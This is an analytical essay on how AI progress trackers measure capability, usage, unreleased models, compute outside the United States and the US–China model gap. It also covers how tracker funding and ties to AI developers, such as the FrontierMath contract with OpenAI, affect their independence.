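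A developer's choice of categories can affect the conclusions. Anthropic's June edition sorts outputs into more than 30 types, of which explanations are the most common, at 17% of conversations. A company that combined explanations with guidance, at 11%, would report that more than a quarter of conversations gave people information or advice. Developers also have a commercial interest in which results they publish.

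Outsiders have little chance to check the labels against the conversations. OpenAI lets researchers download summary data. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only aggregate results to analyze independently. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that published analyses often answer developers' questions rather than outside researchers'. The pilot reduces that problem, but the researchers still had to trust Anthropic's sampling and classification. Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw chats, but a developer could let independent auditors label a small sample from users who agree to it.

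### Whether capability turns into delegated work

For timelines, usage data is mainly useful for showing whether people hand over the work that models appear able to do. A model might finish week-long tasks in METR's tests while most users still give it ten-minute jobs, because they don't trust it, can't easily check its output or haven't reorganized their own work. The economic effects would then lag behind the time horizon METR measures.

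There is some evidence of such a lag. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about two thirds or more of respondents reported no use of AI agents even in the business functions that used them most. At Anthropic, by contrast, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked by August 2026 (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Part of this difference is due to the later date, and Anthropic is better placed than most companies to use agents because it makes them.

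The most informative trend would be how much autonomy users give AI on the same tasks in the same product from one edition to the next. The June comparison between Claude Code and chat doesn't show this because it covers two products at about the same time. If autonomy stayed flat for a year while time horizons kept doubling, that would be a reason to expect slower economic change, but not to think that the models had stopped improving.

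## Unreleased models and dependence on developer disclosure

Developers control much of the information that trackers use. They own the records behind the usage indexes, and they often withhold the details that Epoch AI needs to estimate training compute. METR runs its own tests, but it needs access to each model and enough tokens for long tasks. It also needs a service that doesn't store its private tasks, since stored tasks could end up in training data.

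Developers have been disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers out of 100 on what they make public, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models. Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition introduced new questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

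METR tells readers not to treat its list of time horizons as "a complete record of the most capable models". It publishes a horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, so results for unreleased models are held back until release. The test runs take about a day, but software failures and checks for cheating extend the process to at least one or two weeks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week delay leaves the chart only about 9% behind. The chart is affected more when METR skips a leading model altogether, as it has done several times.

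### Whether public trends understate progress

Developers use models internally before they release them. For example, a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks separate dates for when staff got Claude Mythos Preview and when Anthropic released it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that AI progress is accelerating but that people can see this only if they count unreleased models.

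A constant delay in releasing models lowers the public chart without making progress look slower. If a developer's best internal model improves by 14 ECI points a year and the public gets each model four months late, the public chart is almost 5 points too low but still rises by 14 points a year. If the delay grows from two months to six during the year, the public sees only eight months of progress that year, and the chart rises by about 9 points. Public trends therefore understate the rate of progress if delays are getting longer, or if progress has sped up too recently for the resulting models to be public.

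### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment except free tokens.

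*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline METR's requests and that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. METR could analyze Anthropic's scores but not reproduce them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was probably about two times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

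The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the AECI includes internal benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fit the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

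METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. These models made a small difference to the estimate. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of about 1.7, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise to 1.9 to the newer internal models. They mattered more for the shape of the trend. The later internal models make it harder to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then continued at its old rate, an argument that the public models alone leave open. However, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well.

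dprkay's charts also give a rough idea of how far ahead the unreleased models were. Two of them share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. The comparison covers two models that may be close relatives of the public ones, so the lead could be much larger at other times.

Public data also shows the acceleration, so Wildeford's claim that only internal models reveal it is too strong. Since the late-2025 break that nostalgebraist noticed in Anthropic's scores on the ordinary ECI, those scores have risen about 1.8 times as fast as before, which is close to METR's estimate. But informed outsiders did underestimate the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

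nostalgebraist also suggests a different cause. Anthropic may simply be getting the speedup from reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier. A forecaster would then have little reason to expect a third speedup, whereas help from AI in building the next models could keep increasing. METR thinks that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. It saw Anthropic's internal reinforcement learning data, which could help to settle the question, but readers have much less to go on.

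Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

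The assessment also showed that a disclosure's wording can mislead. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below 2, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", especially since Anthropic has a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed that threshold.

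### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how well its agents do the work its own staff give them. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that reviews coding sessions, judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

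OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. Agents now complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, is more cautious. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though agents are automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, since the two companies may differ and the two findings rest on different measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's rate applies to the whole industry.

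### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses the ECI scores of the models each company was using to estimate their 80% time horizons on METR's scale. These estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His estimate for the best model available on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

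Researchers inside a company can use its newest models, so lack of access can't explain the gap. But the comparison depends on several other premises, and Naam himself lists three objections to it.

One concern is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Naam uses it to estimate time horizons because METR has no precise ones for many recent models. ECI scores have predicted METR's horizons well in the past, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found a similar correlation for Anthropic's version. But METR has very few tasks long enough to check whether the relationship holds for today's best models.

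The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. At METR's average slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. If the "working week" reported from METR's November update refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 8 hours.

The table compares these figures with the internal ones. The last row is based on the assumption that a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks corresponds to a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

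| Success rate | Horizon from benchmarks | Horizon in internal work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.7 hours (Naam, from ECI scores) | 12 minutes (OpenAI) | 133 |
| 80% | 26.7 hours (Naam, from ECI scores) | 9 minutes (Google) | 177 |
| 80% | about 8 hours (from METR's update) | 12 minutes (OpenAI) | about 40 |
| 50% | about 40 hours (from METR's update) | a little over 2 hours (OpenAI) | about 18 |

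Without the ECI, the gap at 80% is still about 40-fold, which supports Naam's 33-fold ratio much better than his 133-fold one. These comparisons are rough, partly because the internal figures come from different months.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, because each compares a company's work with its own models' scores. It could explain part of the larger ratios, but probably not much. Even Fable 5.2, released in November, is only 5 ECI points ahead of Astra. That is about four months of progress at the industry's recent rate, which would correspond to a little over one doubling of the horizon. Outsiders can't check this against Anthropic's own work because the company hasn't published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible.

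The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checks that its tasks are well specified, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to get a result from an idea that doesn't work. Suppose one request in ten were impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the possible ones, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. At METR's average slope, the agent's 80% horizon on possible tasks would be 2.2 times as long as the one measured on all requests, and its 50% horizon 1.3 times as long. The gap would shrink to about 15-fold at both success rates. One in ten is only an illustration, but impossible tasks would explain why the gap is larger at 80%.

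The two sets of horizons also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the work would take, probably for a researcher who knows the code. If such a researcher needs a third of a newcomer's time, adjusting for this reduces a 15-fold gap to fivefold. Adjusting for human help would widen the gap. METR's agents work alone, while many of the successes at OpenAI involved a researcher stepping in, so the internal horizons for unaided work would be shorter.

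Naam is therefore probably right that METR's horizons are several times too long as a guide to real research tasks, but the true factor could be well below 33.

He also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict, citing the small rise in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. This evidence is weaker because it covers only four months and OpenAI says its researchers have given agents higher-level work over time. If the two-hour tasks in June were mostly bug fixes and those in October included designing experiments, the success rate could stay flat while the agents improved. Rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model would avoid this problem.

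METR's finding and Naam's can both be true. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while agents at OpenAI still struggle to finish short, real work tasks reliably. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a fivefold gap equals about eight months of progress, and a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months. The unreleased Anthropic models in dprkay's comparison were only about three weeks ahead of public ones. On this evidence, forecasters who rely on public test scores are more likely to overestimate what AI can do in real work than to underestimate it because of unreleased models.

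### Getting better data from developers

Outside assessors who work inside a company can see data that no public tracker has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started to get "employee-like access", and Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

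METR had much less data for its earlier reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and a right to disclose redactions, but the public saw less of the most important material.

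METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes periodic reviews of this kind for each developer, which METR would combine into public assessments of the whole industry. For tracking progress, repetition matters as much as access. The Anthropic assessment compares the past year with earlier years, but readers can't tell whether the acceleration is continuing unless METR repeats the same measurements.

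Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. Publication would also let competitors and outside scientists learn from the findings. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of this ideal, although METR was open about where.

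Developers can have both commercial and non-commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Someone who worries about the pace of AI development could reasonably accept less outside checking for that reason. The argument is stronger for hiding training methods than for hiding test scores, which reveal little about how a company achieved them.

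Voluntary disclosure can stop at any time, so some people want the law to require it. OpenAI says developers should be required to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models, but the law exempts those summaries from public records requests. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could uncover the redacted evidence once, but it wouldn't provide regular data over time.

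A narrow reporting duty could do that without revealing much about training. Each quarter, developers could publish their best internal model's scores on a fixed set of benchmarks, the date staff got access to it, and its success rate on delegated work, broken down by task length. The law would have to specify how to estimate the time a task would take a human and how to count interventions. Otherwise, one company's two-hour task could be another's six-hour task, and their time horizons would not be comparable.

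## Models and computing power outside the United States

In July 2026, only three of the roughly 60 sites in Epoch AI's data center hub were in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The hub covered about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time. By mid-September it had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI, so its analysts had added many sites that were already running in July. A count of sites per country therefore depends partly on where analysts have looked, and American analysts have more information about sites in their own country.

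### Why trackers miss more abroad

Local governments in the United States typically put building and air quality permits online. Practice varies in other countries, and without permits Epoch AI knows much less about what a company plans to build, especially before construction starts. Missing permits therefore weaken projections more than estimates of current capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's older data on computing clusters to compare countries. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned projects.

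Satellite images of Chinese data centers are also slightly harder to read. American substations stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building, so only the cables show. Analysts therefore rely more on the cooling equipment and generators to tell a data center from a warehouse.

Language and company ownership make Chinese computing power hard to track. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) introduces SemiAnalysis's model of over 1,000 Chinese data centers. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese. ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the country's data center capacity, is private and files no annual report with US regulators. Several of the largest landlords have also never listed their shares. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

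Epoch AI tries to compensate by including smaller sites abroad than it would in the United States. This makes its list more balanced but can't make up for missing documents.

METR's problem is instead finding a service that doesn't store its private tasks. It can choose among providers for an open-weight model, but for a closed Chinese model it would have to trust the developer's own service not to store them. METR added DeepSeek-V3 to its chart in late June 2025, six months after the model's release, but it added Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, within two weeks of release. Every model it added from then until early May 2026 was American.

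### Where the chips are

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records are a good way to track them. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates by country based on these records and on China's domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

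China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Chip counts are misleading because they include older, less powerful chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before US export controls began in October 2022, but these have the computing power of only about 62,000 H100s.

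These estimates are based on where chips are located, not who uses them. Chinese cloud companies also lease data centers overseas and rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. Everlyn and colleagues expect the leased overseas capacity to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. Chinese developers therefore have access to more than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't settle this, because it tracks ownership rather than use.

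### Smuggled chips

Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stewart notes that the servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers.

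The trade might appear only in Chinese records because selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so importers there have less to hide. But the mismatch doesn't prove smuggling. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin, so servers made in Malaysia and shipped through a third country could produce a similar gap.

An earlier report, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates total chip smuggling through 2025 in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Analysts lower that figure to account for doubtful allegations, then raise it to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined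 estimate is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if investigators detect 10% of it than if they detect 80%. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 is fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates build on the same 2024 model of the gray market.

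China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by then. Including smuggled chips, the total was about 1.9 million, but it could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

### Huawei's Horinger data center

Epoch AI's most detailed study of a Chinese site covers Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't house powerful AI chips. That leaves four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 MW of IT power.

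The analysts then checked which buildings were running. In one image, water vapor rises above a cooling tower. In others, colored traces surround the fans because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses a local government announcement that Huawei had filed completion papers in September, and assumes three more months to install the servers.

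The database entry lists 170 MW of IT power for the three buildings. This figure is lower than an estimate based on the cooling equipment alone because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the site would have about a third more computing power.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips at Horinger by assuming that Huawei installed what it had been selling four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. If the Colossus figure is exact, Horinger's interval runs from about 3% to 12%, so the site is far behind even at the high end.

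SemiAnalysis puts China's data centers at over 24 GW, or 43% of its US figure of 56 GW, but China's share of AI computing power since 2022 is 14% of the US share. Weaker chips explain part of the gap. Horinger, in China, has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at OpenAI's Abilene site. The power figures also include ordinary data centers, and many Chinese facilities have empty space.

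Comparing single sites exaggerates the national difference, because the figure is 7% for the sites and 14% for the countries. China seems to spread its chips more thinly across sites. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One was Huawei's site in Wuhu, whose estimated capacity Epoch AI revised in November to only 53,000 H100-equivalents. A larger site that the analysts missed would change the ranking of Chinese data centers, but it would affect the national estimate less, because that estimate comes mainly from trade and production data.

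Horinger probably won't catch up soon. The only new building under construction in August should open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's factories are another limit. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Europe, the Gulf and India

Judging by chip imports, countries other than the United States and China together account for about 18% of the computing power added since 2022. SemiAnalysis gives regional totals of about 14 GW for Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined and 15 GW for Asia and the Pacific excluding China. These totals don't include separate figures for the Gulf states, which are counted with Europe, or for India, which is counted with Japan and Australia.

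Customs data is more promising for these places because it is available by country. But a country that imports chips may pass them on, as Malaysia may have done, or rent them to foreign companies. Announcements are a poor substitute, as the delays at Khazna's site in the United Arab Emirates show.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between American and Chinese models is the difference between the best model from each country on a stated measure and date. It can be a difference in scores or a lag, meaning the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

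The AI Index's gap of 2.7% in March 2026 is a difference in Arena ratings. If the leading models had ratings of about 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means little because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary, as it is with the ECI. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the figure to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

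Most other measures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, which could be better than the open ones.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings, US and Chinese models | March 2026 | 2.7% |
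| ECI, closed and open-weight models | Average since January 2026 | 8 points, 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model | December 3, 2026 | 31 points, 93 days |

The 8-point and four-month gaps in the ECI row come from Epoch AI. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months of progress, but both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. Suppose an American model scores 160 in January and its successor scores 168 in May. A Chinese model that scores 160 the day after the successor's release is 8 points behind, but it matches what the American model scored only four months earlier.

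The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before the comparison, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Two people using the same index can therefore correctly report a lag of about two months or about three, depending on when they measure it.

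Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice as many as Kimi, so being open-weight alone doesn't explain the lag either.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It finds that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If these rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But METR has tested few open models, and 5.5 months is longer than METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023, so this is weak evidence that the gap is closing.

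The choice of benchmarks matters more than these differences. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The lag may be longer on private benchmarks because developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, though the private benchmarks may also test different skills. Old benchmarks can hide a gap too. SemiAnalysis gives DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o nearly equal scores, 94.1 and 95.5, on a set of tests suited to earlier models.

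In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best model. Converting this gap to months would require knowing how fast scores on those tasks were rising.

The lag on public tests is therefore roughly three or four months, but the lag in less familiar work could be twice as long. Raschka notes that none of these figures includes unreleased American models. The commercial gap is much larger. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Stewart.

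### Chinese benchmarks and official counts

Chinese researchers publish their own benchmarks and rankings. C-Eval, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and elsewhere released in 2023, has nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. OpenCompass, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and SuperCLUE rank models on broader sets of tests. These benchmarks measure how well models handle Chinese and know subjects such as Chinese law, which English benchmarks can't show.

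The Chinese government also sets targets for computing power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target for 2025 of 300 EFLOPS, or 3 × 10^20 operations per second, using 32-bit numbers. An H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 such operations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. Reading the target as 8-bit operations, the basis of Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, would wrongly give only about 150,000. Neither number is comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of China's AI chips, because the target covers national computing capacity in general, including supercomputers and ordinary data centers.

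## Funding and independence of trackers

A tracker depends on others for money, and it may depend on AI developers for access to their models. A developer may have the right to block or edit what the tracker publishes. The tracker's staff may come from developers or hope to work for them later, and its funders may already believe that AI is dangerous or that it is a good investment. A tracker can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can test their unreleased models only if they agree. Epoch AI has had contracts with four developers, but it can count cooling towers in satellite images without anyone's permission.

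### Who pays

| Tracker | Main funding | Amounts disclosed | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, a foundation | $47.8 million since 2022 | Paid contracts |
| METR | Many donors | About $14 million of revenue in fiscal 2024 | Free tokens, no payments |
| AI Index | Stanford HAI and partners | None | Google and OpenAI have been supporting partners |
| Artificial Analysis | Business customers | None | Sells benchmarking to AI companies |
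| Arena | Venture capital and customers | $250 million raised in 2025 and early 2026 | Sells evaluations to developers it ranks |

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about 96% of the total, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.7 million in March for the data center hub. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and expected to spend $1 billion in 2026. Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically or sell much more paid work if it lost Coefficient Giving's grants, which in 2025 equaled only about 2% of the funder's AI safety spending.

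Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as government agencies and investment firms. It doesn't publish what they paid, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from AI developers.

METR names many donors but doesn't say how much they gave. The donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving is not on the list. The revenue figure in the table comes from METR's tax filing, via GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*.

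Some donors own stakes in the companies that trackers study. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave Epoch AI $600,000, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, long the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, invested in the same round. So did Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Sciences supports both Epoch AI and METR.

Money of this kind may soon matter much more. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but expected to give $250 million in 2026. If AI shares crashed, trackers could lose funding when people most wanted to know whether progress had slowed.

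Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects the gains to come in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it gives an organization that estimates chip sales a financial interest in optimism about chips. The portfolio is diversified, so any one estimate probably has a tiny effect on its value.

### The FrontierMath contract

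The clearest funding conflict at a tracker so far involved Epoch AI's math benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on the benchmark, where no earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

Few people noticed OpenAI's role in the benchmark until January 2025, when a contractor who had worked on it wrote about it on LessWrong. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid discussing problems by email so that the questions wouldn't leak, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

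Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organization had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around the time of the o3 announcement, and Besiroglu said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Staff had told some mathematicians, but not all, that an AI developer was funding the work, and they hadn't named the developer. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

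Epoch AI then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside as a holdout set.

If a model does much better on the other 250 problems than on the 50 in the holdout set, the developer may have trained it on the solutions. But this comparison detects only large effects. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence. A developer that can read the questions could also train on similar mathematics without using the problems themselves. The holdout set wouldn't reveal this, because it contains the same kind of problems.

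In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. Both scores could be accurate, because the model version, the computing power and the set of problems were different. But Epoch AI published a much lower score than its client had, which is evidence that the contract hadn't bought favorable results.

Besiroglu promised that future contributors would learn about industry funding and data access before they took part. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partner. OpenAI is still a client, and Epoch AI's list of 2026 projects includes a FrontierMath data audit for the company, probably the one that corrected many of the benchmark's problems. Listing the project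 lets readers ask whom the corrections helped. Fixing wrong answers should raise the scores of all strong models, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

### Rules about money and staff

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the share of its income that comes from people at AI developers, which Epoch AI and METR don't. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves paid nothing. Transluce holds no shares in developers, and staff with a significant financial interest in a developer can't evaluate that developer's models.

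These donations could bias an evaluator for or against the company it assesses. Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, received about five times as much from employees of OpenAI's main competitor as from OpenAI employees. Its policy therefore requires it to disclose funding from competitors' employees along with its results.

METR says in *Why donate?* that it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its rules used to be looser. In an undated fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if these gifts made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers.

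Both policies focus on employees, so they can miss donations from other people with a financial stake in AI developers. Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so its 32% figure wouldn't include a donation from someone who had recently left Anthropic with valuable shares. METR's rule doesn't mention former employees or outside investors.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies but doesn't say how much they are worth. A developer could make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing its free tokens, though METR could still pay to test a public model.

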